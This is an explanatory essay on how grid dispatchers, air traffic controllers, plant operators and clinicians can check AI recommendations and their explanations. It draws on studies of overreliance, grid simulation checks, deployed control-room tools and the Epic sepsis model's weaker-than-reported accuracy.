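Dispatchers at transmission operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids, reroute power by switching lines on and off, change how much power stations produce and, if necessary, limit consumption. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) reports that when dispatchers see a problem coming, they mostly work out a solution from experience and then confirm it in simulation software. Checking a solution is therefore already part of their job before an AI recommends one.

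The time an operator has to check a recommendation depends more on the decision than on the industry. Switching a line takes moments, but starting a power station can take hours, so the dispatcher has to order it well before it is needed. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, note that staff who balance air traffic up to seven days ahead have ample time to review a recommendation. A controller with two aircraft on converging paths may have a minute or less.

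The system also keeps changing while the operator checks. A patient's X-ray would look much the same ten minutes later, but wind power and demand can shift enough in that time to make good advice bad. Several dispatchers act on the same interconnected grid at once, so advice that looks right from one desk can clash with what a colleague is about to do. A list of influential inputs won't reveal the clash if the colleague's plan was never an input.

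Serious emergencies are rare, so operators get little practice in the situations where wrong advice would do the most harm. Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid operator RTE, fear that persuasive recommendations could gradually weaken dispatchers' deep knowledge of their own part of the grid, with potentially catastrophic results when the software fails. They offer no measurements, but the fall in adenoma detection after clinics adopted AI suggests the worry is reasonable.

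### Testing a switching action

Suppose three parallel lines carry wind power from the coast to a city. Line A can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW), and lines B and C can carry 700 MW each. An AI assistant warns that line A will overload within the hour and recommends switching it off. It lists the rising wind, the time of day and the present load on line A as the inputs that influenced it most.

Switching off a line to prevent an overload is less strange than it sounds, because power does not divide itself according to how much each line can bear. In the simplified calculation that engineers use for quick estimates,

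flow on a line = angle difference between its two ends ÷ reactance

The angle difference measures how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other, and reactance is the line's opposition to alternating current. All three lines join the same two substations, so the angle difference is the same for each, and a line with half the reactance carries twice the power. If line A has half the reactance of the others, it takes half of the total flow even though it is the weakest. At the forecast flow of 840 MW, it would carry 420 MW while B and C had plenty of spare capacity.

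To test the recommendation, the dispatcher can first run a load-flow calculation, which works out how much power each line will carry given what every power station produces, what every area consumes and which switches are closed. The dispatcher then repeats the calculation with each component removed in turn, because operators run grids to survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists N-1 alongside the limits on heat and voltage as the constraints on a grid's operating state.

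| Situation | Load on A | Load on B and C, each | Highest load if one line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 560 MW, all lines on | 70% | 20% | 93% (on A) |
| In an hour, 840 MW, all lines on | 105% | 30% | 140% (on A) |
| 840 MW, A switched off | none | 60% | 120% (on B or C) |
| 700 MW, A switched off | none | 50% | 100% (on B or C) |

The recommended action passes the load-flow calculation, with B and C at 60% of their limits, but it fails the N-1 test. If line B broke down, line C would have to carry all 840 MW. A persistent overload could make line C disconnect automatically, and the city would then lose all its power from the coast.

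The last row shows a way to rescue the idea. The dispatcher switches off line A and also has power stations near the city produce 140 MW more while the coast produces 140 MW less, a measure called redispatching. With line A left on, the dispatcher would have to shift 240 MW, because A would take two-thirds of the flow if B or C failed. So the advice was useful but incomplete. (The example ignores voltages, and a real dispatcher would leave some margin below 100%.)

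None of this required the dispatcher to know whether the list of inputs was faithful, because the table would be the same even if every item on the list were wrong. The calculation also confirms part of the warning by showing that line A will overload if 840 MW arrives.

The N-1 test takes many more runs on a real grid. One research benchmark grid has 186 lines, so testing the loss of each line takes 186 calculations, and more if generators are included. Faster software gives dispatchers more capacity to check advice. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a new analysis platform that speeds up its standard security calculations at least tenfold, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

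The assistant can also run the test before it displays anything. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-4o that proposes repairs to a faulty grid. Separate software applies each proposal to a model of the network, runs a load-flow calculation and returns the result, so the agent can try again if a line is still loaded above 100% of its capacity or a voltage is more than 5% from its normal value. A dispatcher has better grounds for trusting that result than an LLM's written rationale, because the result comes from a physics calculation. But the dispatcher should see the calculation's output directly, since an LLM could summarise it wrongly.

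### Forecasts and plans that run for hours

The weak point in the example is the figure of 840 MW. If it comes from a learned weather or demand model, the simulation doesn't check it, so an action can pass the test and still be unsafe when the forecast is wrong. If the wind is stronger than forecast and 1,000 MW arrives, lines B and C would share 860 MW after the shift of 140 MW, and the loss of either would load the other to 123%. The dispatcher can rerun the test with higher and lower figures, but has to know how wrong the forecast tends to be to choose them.

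Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, tested whether switching actions planned by an AI system still work when the forecast is wrong. They planned for one forecast, then changed the wind either by 10% everywhere or by 25% up in one half of the grid and 25% down in the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with overloads the researchers call "potentially disastrous". No people took part, so the study did not test anyone's ability to judge the actions. The result does suggest that dispatchers would use their time better by rerunning actions under altered forecasts, which would expose those that fail when the forecast is wrong, than by reading the AI's reasons.

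Operators can check forecasts sooner than doctors can check diagnoses. An hour later they know how much power came from the coast, and after a few months they know how far off the forecasts usually are. Engineers can even check a predicted overload that the dispatcher prevented, by running the simulation with the actual wind and demand to see whether it would have happened. This record will still be of little help in judging forecasts for a kind of storm that has never hit the grid.

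A plan for a whole day is harder to check than a single action. A day planned in five-minute steps has 288 decisions, and testing the loss of each of 186 lines at every step takes 53,568 load-flow calculations for one plan under one forecast. A computer can do these calculations, but they can show only that the plan stays within the limits if the forecast holds, not that it is a good plan.

On one difficult day in the simulations by Fuxjäger and colleagues, three settings of the same system relieved the congestion in completely different ways. The setting that combined switching with redispatching needed about 60% less redispatching than a plan without switching, and about 80% fewer switching operations than a plan without redispatching. A dispatcher can compare such plans by cost and number of switches without knowing how the AI found them. The dispatcher must still judge which plan leaves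 more room to handle surprises later in the day. Marot and colleagues point out that current tools test one moment at a time and leave it to the operator to think ahead.

### Alerts that no simulation can test

An anomaly score gives the operator even less to check. Software might rate a transformer's sensor readings as 93% likely to be abnormal, or flag a burst of network traffic as an attack. The operator has no recommended action to simulate and often no equation that links the score to a fault. The operator can send someone to look, compare an independent sensor or wait, much like the physician with the yellow patch on the X-ray.

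The most relevant experiment comes from drone security. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to review 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The participants were chosen for their experience with AI or machine learning and stood in for working security staff. The system's verdict was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six, and its confidence did not indicate which were which. One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing inputs and rerunning the model. A third could ask an LLM for the same information in ordinary language.

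| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved overall accuracy, but people who had started with the right answer were much more likely to abandon it for a wrong one, especially after a conversation. These results closely resemble those of the medical experiments. Written rationales also increased agreement with AI advice in *Fool Me Once?*, where the AI was right equally often.

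The last row probably makes the damage look larger than it was. It covers only alerts on which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The AI gave six wrong verdicts in total, so each participant contributed very few of these alerts. If every decision was a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the verdict, a rough estimate from the other rows is that participants rejected about 30% of the wrong verdicts without explanations, 30% with the dashboard and 20% with the conversation. They accepted about 76% of the right verdicts without explanations and 93% with either kind. By this estimate, the dashboard helped participants accept right verdicts but did not help them reject wrong ones.

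This happened even though participants could change an input and see how the model responded. That kind of test reveals what a model depends on, but even knowing exactly why the model called some traffic an attack does not show whether it was one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making people compare the AI's claim with a specific trend in the data before they confirm a countermeasure, but they have not tested this.

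In some tasks operators can see for themselves whether the AI is right, but they may still judge it by the wrong standard. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants image sequences of railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had drawn the highlights by hand and left some of the people in the images unmarked. In the first of three experiments, 33 volunteers from a university's participant pool, rather than train drivers or safety auditors, rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

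The instructions stated that the AI only detected people and could not assess danger. Even so, the strongest influence on the ratings across the experiments was where the missed person stood in relation to the tracks. This is sensible for a train driver, since failing to detect someone on the rails is far worse than failing to detect someone on the platform. But a detector that misses a clearly visible person at a safe distance may also miss a similar person on the rails, so an auditor who rates the error as minor will underestimate the risk.

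### AI tools in live use on the grid

NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools to automate the search for switching actions were partially developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but it considers the technology early-stage. GridOptions at TenneT, one of the first of these tools to use AI in a control room, recommends ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours.

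GridOptions shows the operator several strategies rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. The strategies make different trade-offs, for example between physical safety limits and the complexity of the switching (*GridOptions Tool* describes the method). The operator checks which lines would be overloaded, and at which hours, if nobody intervened, then compares the strategies and opens a table of the load on each grid element. A drawing of the substation shows which switches to operate. This information is mostly about what each strategy would do to the grid, which dispatchers are trained to judge, and very little of it explains how the AI arrived at the strategy.

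In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Research in this area rarely involves working operators. The eight averaged 90 out of 100 on practical tasks, such as finding the right table, and 69 on a trust questionnaire. Three also rated the tool's workload as minimal and its usability as high, but the researchers had picked two of the three because they had done best on the tasks.

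GridOptions seems pleasant to use, and the operators were not blindly enthusiastic about it. The test did not include a bad strategy, so it is unknown whether they would notice one. Viebahn and colleagues propose testing this next. They also argue that showing evidence for and against several options reduces overreliance. This is plausible, but the radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses mostly followed the first entry when it was wrong. GridOptions may well do better, because dispatchers can consult a load table and the radiologists had nothing comparable.

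Switzerland's grid operator has gone further and removed the recommendation step. Its AI tool decides how much control energy to activate. Control energy is the reserve power that corrects imbalances between supply and demand and keeps the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. According to Swissgrid (2026), the first version only gave advice, and sceptical operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help run it in the control centre. Between January and May 2025, it changed the tool to select and activate the energy automatically, while operators regularly check the results.

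An explanation comes too late to stop a mistake the software has already made, so checking here means reviewing outcomes. That may be fair for this task, because the imbalance is measurable, the decisions are frequent, and staff can afterwards compare the cost with that of other choices. Swissgrid also acknowledges that the task is too complex for people to analyse in real time, so a busy operator's approval of each activation might have been a formality. This arrangement would be much harder to defend for a rare decision that could black out a city.

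In April 2026, the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with their analyses but does not intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026).

### How air traffic controllers learn where a tool fails

Air traffic controllers already work with software that is often wrong. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) draws on observations of work in two UK operations rooms and of simulator training sessions, and on conversations with 12 working controllers and with instructors at a training college. The controllers use tools that predict when two aircraft will come too close. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never real, and that the skill was in weeding those out. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and had learned from experience where to be careful.

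Controllers also pass this knowledge on within their watch, the team that works the same shifts. They tell each other which functions to rely on and what has caught them out, and different watches develop different habits. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool does not have to be perfectly dependable, as long as its users can recognise the situations in which it fails.

This is much more hopeful than the situation in medicine, where an emergency physician may never find out whether the software was right. Controllers see within minutes whether two aircraft would have come close, and this happens many times a shift. They can also check a warning against heights and headings on the radar display. But observation and interviews cannot show how often controllers dismiss a correct warning, and the controllers may not know either. The tools in the study gave warnings, not AI explanations,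 so the study also cannot show whether an explanation would have helped.

Knowledge of this kind can also go out of date. *The Black Box Problem* (2025) describes how a model's behaviour can change after retraining in ways its users do not understand. If a new version fails in different situations, a watch's shared experience could lead its members to trust the model when they should now be careful.

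More demanding AI is coming to the operations room. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through the simulator curriculum that trainee controllers must pass, with expert instructors involved in the assessment. This tests whether the agents can control traffic, and it could give controllers an early list of situations the agents handle badly. It does not test whether controllers would notice an agent's mistakes.

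### Process plants and nuclear control rooms

The largest of the plant studies, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated formaldehyde factory. In it, 92 stand-ins for operators, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handled three equipment failures. One group had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. Another also had an AI system that detected faults early, described their consequences and listed the steps to recover.

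In the two simpler failures, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and performed better overall. The system made almost no difference in the third, a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms, which was the scenario most like a real emergency. A simpler measure helped more there. When the researchers compared two groups without AI, the group whose unimportant alarms were filtered out made fewer errors.

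The AI system's steps were a shortened version of the standard procedure, adapted to the situation, so participants could have checked them against it. In the first scenario, they opened significantly fewer procedures than the group without AI. This was efficient because the advice suited the fault, but if the advice had been wrong, they would have been less likely to have the correct instructions in front of them. The scenarios involved failures of the plant's equipment but not of the AI, so it is unknown how many participants would have noticed wrong advice.

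Such a system can be designed to give the operator a firmer basis for judgment than a post-hoc explanation. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation system for the same simulated plant that combines a learned controller with a diagram of causes and effects, which engineers build from expert knowledge and physical equations. The diagram scores each possible action by how good the result would be under each possible fault, weighted by that fault's probability. An engineer can question every link and number in the diagram, but not the learned controller.

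Nuclear researchers have long studied this approach. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that such a system improved the quality of nuclear operators' diagnoses in a 1991 test, which the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran on a full simulator. The system applied rules that people had written, so an explanation could show which rules it had used. Abbas and colleagues summarise a later experiment in which a support system for identifying the right procedure in an abnormal situation cut errors by 25%, but the participants were 32 graduate students.

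Newer designs add an LLM. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States combined a physics-based tool that diagnoses faults with an LLM that puts the diagnosis into words, and warned that the LLM needs constraints to keep it from giving misleading information (AIwire (2024)). Because the two are separate, staff can compare the LLM's text with the tool's diagnosis. Kovesdi, at Idaho National Laboratory, suggests a chat interface for nuclear staff who are unfamiliar with machine learning. Given the drone experiment, a plant would be wise to test how readily its staff accept wrong answers from such an interface before installing it.

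*The Black Box Problem* reports that nuclear plants so far use AI mainly outside safety functions, and warns that reactor operators may not have time to check a recommendation against the sensor readings. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, observe that AI models diagnose plant states well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present the results to operators.

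### The experiment that is missing

There is much less controlled evidence on explanations in infrastructure than in medicine, where several experiments have given hundreds of practising clinicians deliberately wrong advice. The drone study compared explanations when the AI was wrong, but its participants were standing in for real operators. TenneT's evaluation involved working operators but included no bad advice. The formaldehyde study included time pressure and alarms, but its participants were students.

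A more informative experiment would give working dispatchers or controllers a mix of sound and flawed recommendations during a realistic shift, with colleagues beside them. Some would receive explanations, some a simulation tool, some both and some neither. An explanation might add nothing for dispatchers who can simulate an action in 30 seconds, or it might help them choose which simulation to run. Studies of grid tools have not yet distinguished between these possibilities.

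Parts of such an experiment already exist. Skraning (2024) describes a compact reactor simulator at Halden on which researchers test operators individually with failures of the automation itself, including cases in which the automation hides a fault in the plant. A European project on electricity, rail and air traffic has prepared 12 test scenarios and ways to measure operators' trust and workload, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*. A dispatcher can trust a tool and still miss its mistakes, so the scenarios would also need to include wrong recommendations, and researchers would need to count how many the operators catch.

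## Should systems be used if operators cannot check their explanations?

An operator who cannot check a system's explanations may still be right to use it if others have tested its accuracy thoroughly, or if the operator can check its answers another way, as a dispatcher does with a load-flow calculation. But the operator should not treat the explanations as protection against the system's errors. Researchers disagree about how far tested accuracy can replace an explanation. Some think tested accuracy is all a doctor needs, while others fear that a doctor who relies on it alone no longer controls the decision.

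### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that clinicians should rely on rigorously tested systems and not require an explanation of each output. They want tests across many different populations to show that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately harmed. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's behaviour across many cases. But they object to using an explanation to judge a single patient's result, because clinicians often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition.

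Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They point out that a post-hoc explanation typically comes from a second algorithm, which developers fit to the first model's outputs and not to the original patient data. In their view, the explanation gives doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. They also warn that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why. They add that after an accident, an investigator may have to piece together approximate explanations of several components, which can hide the cause.

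Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it. A test of the software alone would have missed the harm in *Fool Me Once?*, where written rationales led doctors to accept wrong findings. The results of a trial with real users would include that harm, along with any benefit.

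Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one. They would require an interpretable model, even if it were less accurate, because the rules for sharing out a scarce treatment should be clear in advance. A trial can show how well the model predicts kidney damage, but not whether kidney damage is a fair basis for the choice. The same argument would apply to software that chose which districts lose power during a shortage.

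Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (*Beyond Explainability*, 2025) extend the case for testing to finance and criminal justice, mainly because testing is cheaper and easier to apply to complex models. But they warn that testing must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque. They would still make developers pay for explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

### Are AI systems like drugs?

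Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that they work. Supporters of testing argue that doctors should be able to use AI on the same terms. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a credence good, something people use because they trust others to have examined it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the FDA approved it and that other experts scrutinise and use it.

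The comparison with drugs whose mechanisms are unknown is a good argument for letting doctors act on some things they cannot explain, but it is a weaker defence of the AI products that hospitals buy. Doctors came to trust those drugs through clinical trials. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without any clinical trial.

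Another difference from drugs is that a model's accuracy can change with a hospital's imaging equipment, although drugs can also work differently in different populations. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays. Its performance collapsed elsewhere because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients. A test on Mount Sinai's patients alone would have given excellent results.

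Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think that drugs are the wrong comparison for AI. Medicine already expects people to know something about the inner workings of complex tools. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that its users need to control. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Explanations could let developers discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

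Cinà and colleagues' radiography comparison is a good argument for training and clear documentation, but it supports less than they want, because it does not show that a doctor needs a heat map for every patient. A radiographer knows how the machine works and how images go wrong in general, and does not need a separate reason for each image. Amann and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding how a system reaches its conclusions in general from understanding one particular output. Doctors use laboratory tests every day because they know which chemical reactions the tests use, even though nobody can explain an individual patient's result.

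### What an explanation might add to a test

Even a thoroughly tested model will be wrong for some patients, and the test results do not show which ones. Amann and colleagues therefore want explanations so that doctors can resolve disagreements with the system. A doctor who gets a surprising recommendation could check whether the inputs that most influenced it make clinical sense. Amann and colleagues expect this to work mostly for systematic errors, such as errors that occur when a patient is unlike the people in the training data, and much less for random ones.

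Amann and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties. Doctors rarely have time to work out why they disagree with a system, and if the doctor and the system make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to resolve. The intensive-care experiments showed a third, since doctors looked longer at unsafe advice but gave most of the extra attention to the recommendation itself. Amann and colleagues still conclude that performance alone is enough only where no explanation is possible. That would be reasonable if the available explanations usually exposed errors, but the experiments published since then mostly show that they don't.

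Cinà and colleagues are more concerned about control. Hospitals can adopt AI quickly and on a large scale, and if clinicians merely carry out its recommendations, nobody at the bedside will be able to object. They argue that AI systems should be tested anyway, so there is no need to choose between testing and explanation. They concede that heat maps are hard to interpret, because a pixel means nothing by itself, but an entry in a health record does have meaning. If the explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless and the clinician finds it worrying, the clinician has a reason to distrust that prediction, and reporting the case might help engineers find a wider fault.

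This is probably the most useful thing an explanation could do for an operator, but it depends on the scores being accurate. The clinician knows what a glucose level is, but may not know that SHAP can give a score of zero to an input that determines the output. If SHAP gave glucose such a score, the clinician would distrust a sound prediction and report a fault that does not exist.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Doctors rely on colleagues' explanations, although these often do not describe how the colleague really reached a judgement and can be biased or overconfident. The reply has some merit, but a doctor can question a colleague, usually knows something about their record and can hold them responsible for bad advice.

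Their better argument comes from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw the AI's output with a heat map were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the output. They were also more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This is an important exception, because most experiments with clinicians have not found this combination. The task may partly explain the result, since a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether a lesion is there.

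Doctors need to be able to give reasons for some decisions because the patient has to share in making them. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an AI system recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts and lists the likely side effects. The patient will want to know why this treatment is better than the alternatives, and saying that the system is usually right does not answer that question. Holm accepts that doctors may sometimes defer to a well-tested system without an explanation, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

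Holm is right about what the patient needs, but today's explanation methods may not provide it. A list of influential inputs might show that the model weighted a gene variant heavily, and the doctor could then look up research on that variant and surgery. But if the list misstates what influenced the model, the patient may agree to the operation for a reason that played no part in the recommendation. Holm argues that simplified explanations, such as those based on the ideal gas law, can still be genuine, but recognises that methods for explaining AI do not yet meet the standard of such tested scientific models.

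### Explanations that let people check the answer

All of these arguments concern whether an explanation helps someone understand the model. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that such understanding hardly matters for a single decision. In their view, an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer, and an unfaithful explanation can do that as well as a faithful one.

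Suppose someone asks an AI system where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and highlights a supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. The reader can confirm the answer at once, even if the model never used that sentence. Now suppose the system rates a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what the system relied on, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, and the reader can find that out only by reading the whole review. Fok and Weld think most explanations in practical use, including most of those in medicine, are like the second one.

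When people can verify answers, even a poor AI system is useful. If the AI is right with probability p, a person working alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct, then

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who can verify its answers would improve from 80% accuracy to 82%, or from 50% to 55%. Without a way to verify the answers, nobody should rely on such a system.

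Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 comparisons from published experiments. In five of them, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 comparisons. In those three, it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

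The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the experiments' results had been published. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help a doctor catch some errors without meeting it.

Fok and Weld's maze examples show why a diagnosis is difficult to verify. A path drawn to an exit proves that the maze has a way out, but it doesn't prove that this exit is the closest of three, because the paths to the other two might be shorter. Similarly, a rationale that lists signs of pneumonia doesn't rule out heart failure, even if every sign is present. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help, but they did not test this.

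People also have to think checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

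In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in mazes of 50 by 50 squares it reduced overreliance. Checking a path takes much less effort than solving a large maze, but only slightly less than solving a small one. In other experiments in the series, people overrelied on the AI less often when the explanation was easier to follow, and when a correct answer earned them more money.

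To check whether an AI's written rationale describes an X-ray correctly, a doctor has to examine the X-ray, which is most of the work of reading it without help. The doctor can save time only by trusting the rationale. This could explain many of the disappointing results of AI explanations in medicine.

However, the maze experiments were unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong suggestion had a visible flaw, everyone knows that a path cannot go through a wall, and participants had practised with immediate feedback. The University of Michigan experiment also had a visible flaw, the colour over the bones, but many clinicians still followed the advice. A path through a wall proves that the suggestion is unsupported, whereas colour over the bones only suggests that something may be wrong, and clinicians have to know how to interpret it.

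A dispatcher's problem is closer to the large maze, because finding a good set of switching actions is hard but testing one in simulation is quick. Doctors have no similarly quick test for most diagnoses.

### When deferring to the AI pays

If operators cannot check the answer either, they have to decide how far to defer to the AI. The usual definition of appropriate reliance does not help them, because it depends on whether the advice was correct, which they learn only afterwards. Fok and Weld suggest asking instead whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to follow the AI, even in the rare case where it is wrong. But a hospital should not count an operator who always follows the AI as a safeguard, because that operator does not protect anyone from the AI's errors.

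Most people fall somewhere between always deferring and never deferring. Suppose advice adds g percentage points to their accuracy when the AI is right and costs them l points when it is wrong. Then

net effect = p × g − (1 − p) × l

The net effect is zero when p = l ÷ (g + l).

The experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which lay people judged moles with AI help, provides figures for both g, the gain when the AI is right, and l, the loss when it is wrong. With a written rationale, g was 13.4 points and l was 21.1, so the help is a net benefit if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. With only a diagnosis and a confidence figure, g was 8.6 and l was 14.6, which raises that threshold to about 63%. The rationale gains 4.8 points more than the plain diagnosis when the AI is right and loses another 6.5 when it is wrong, so it is the better format if the AI is right more than about 58%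 of the time.

| How often the AI is right | Net effect with written rationale, in points | Net effect with diagnosis and confidence only, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 55% | −2.1 | −1.8 |

The formula nearly reproduces the overall gains of 7.7 and 4.8 points that Xu and colleagues reported. It also shows how an unchecked explanation can raise average accuracy while making errors harder to catch. Over 1,000 images, with the AI right on 833, the rationale would produce about 40 more correct answers than the plain diagnosis where the AI was right and about 11 fewer where it was wrong, raising average accuracy by 2.9 points.

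Whether the extra correct answers justify the lost ones depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Most of the improvement in the experiment came on harmless moles, where a correct answer may save a patient an unnecessary appointment. A lost correct answer could mean a missed melanoma. If each lost answer did about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra correct answer did good, the rationale would have no advantage over the plain diagnosis, even if the AI were right 83% of the time.

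The 58% threshold is also imprecise. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly more with the rationale than with the plain diagnosis when the AI was wrong rather than right, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 9.3 percentage points. The figures also describe only lay people. The primary care physicians' accuracy was already very low and wrong advice barely reduced it, so under the formula, advice from almost any system would be worth giving them.

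A more serious problem is that the formula treats g and l as fixed when p changes. People who noticed that the AI was often wrong might follow it less, which would reduce both the gain and the loss, but they might not notice if they rarely learn the correct diagnosis. Suppose a clinic starts using the system on a different group of patients and its accuracy drops from 83% to 55%. Both formats would then leave lay people less accurate than they were without AI, and the rationale format would be slightly worse. An LLM would keep writing equally fluent rationales, so nothing on the screen would show that accuracy had dropped.

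### A sepsis alarm that did worse than its maker reported

Hospitals have relied on a model that performed much worse than its developer's figures suggested. The model, supplied by the electronic records company Epic, warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. More than half of US hospitals have used it, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

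Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the researchers found 63% (University of Michigan IHPI, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis at any later point in their stay, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

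Much of the gap came from how the two sides defined success. Epic's developers had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. But clinicians miss some cases, and an alarm about a patient they are already treating does not help. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores from patients the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened.

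If the alarm had come with an explanation that listed influential inputs, including treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis, an alert clinician could have guessed that the model was following doctors' own decisions. But testing the model against patients' records showed that it scored 63% and that seven out of eight alarms were false, which no number of such explanations would have shown.

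The case supports Ghassemi and colleagues, but it also shows that a tested system is not necessarily safe. Epic had tested its model and the result looked good, so a hospital that relied on Epic's figure could have said it was using a tested product. A test can justify relying on a system nobody can explain only if it is independent, uses patients like the hospital's own, and counts a warning as a success only when staff could have used it.

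Since 2021, other researchers have produced much more of this evidence. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University later compared several hospitals and found that the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Differences like these can push a system below its break-even point. According to TechTarget, Northwell Health reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, which also forecast readmissions and unexpected deterioration. It found 22 studies published up to August 2025, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

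The Michigan results are for the model as it was in 2018 and 2019, and the version a hospital runs today may perform differently. Even if a newer version has done better elsewhere, a hospital can find out how well it works for its own patients only by testing it on its own cases.

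## What do laws and regulators demand of explanations and operators?

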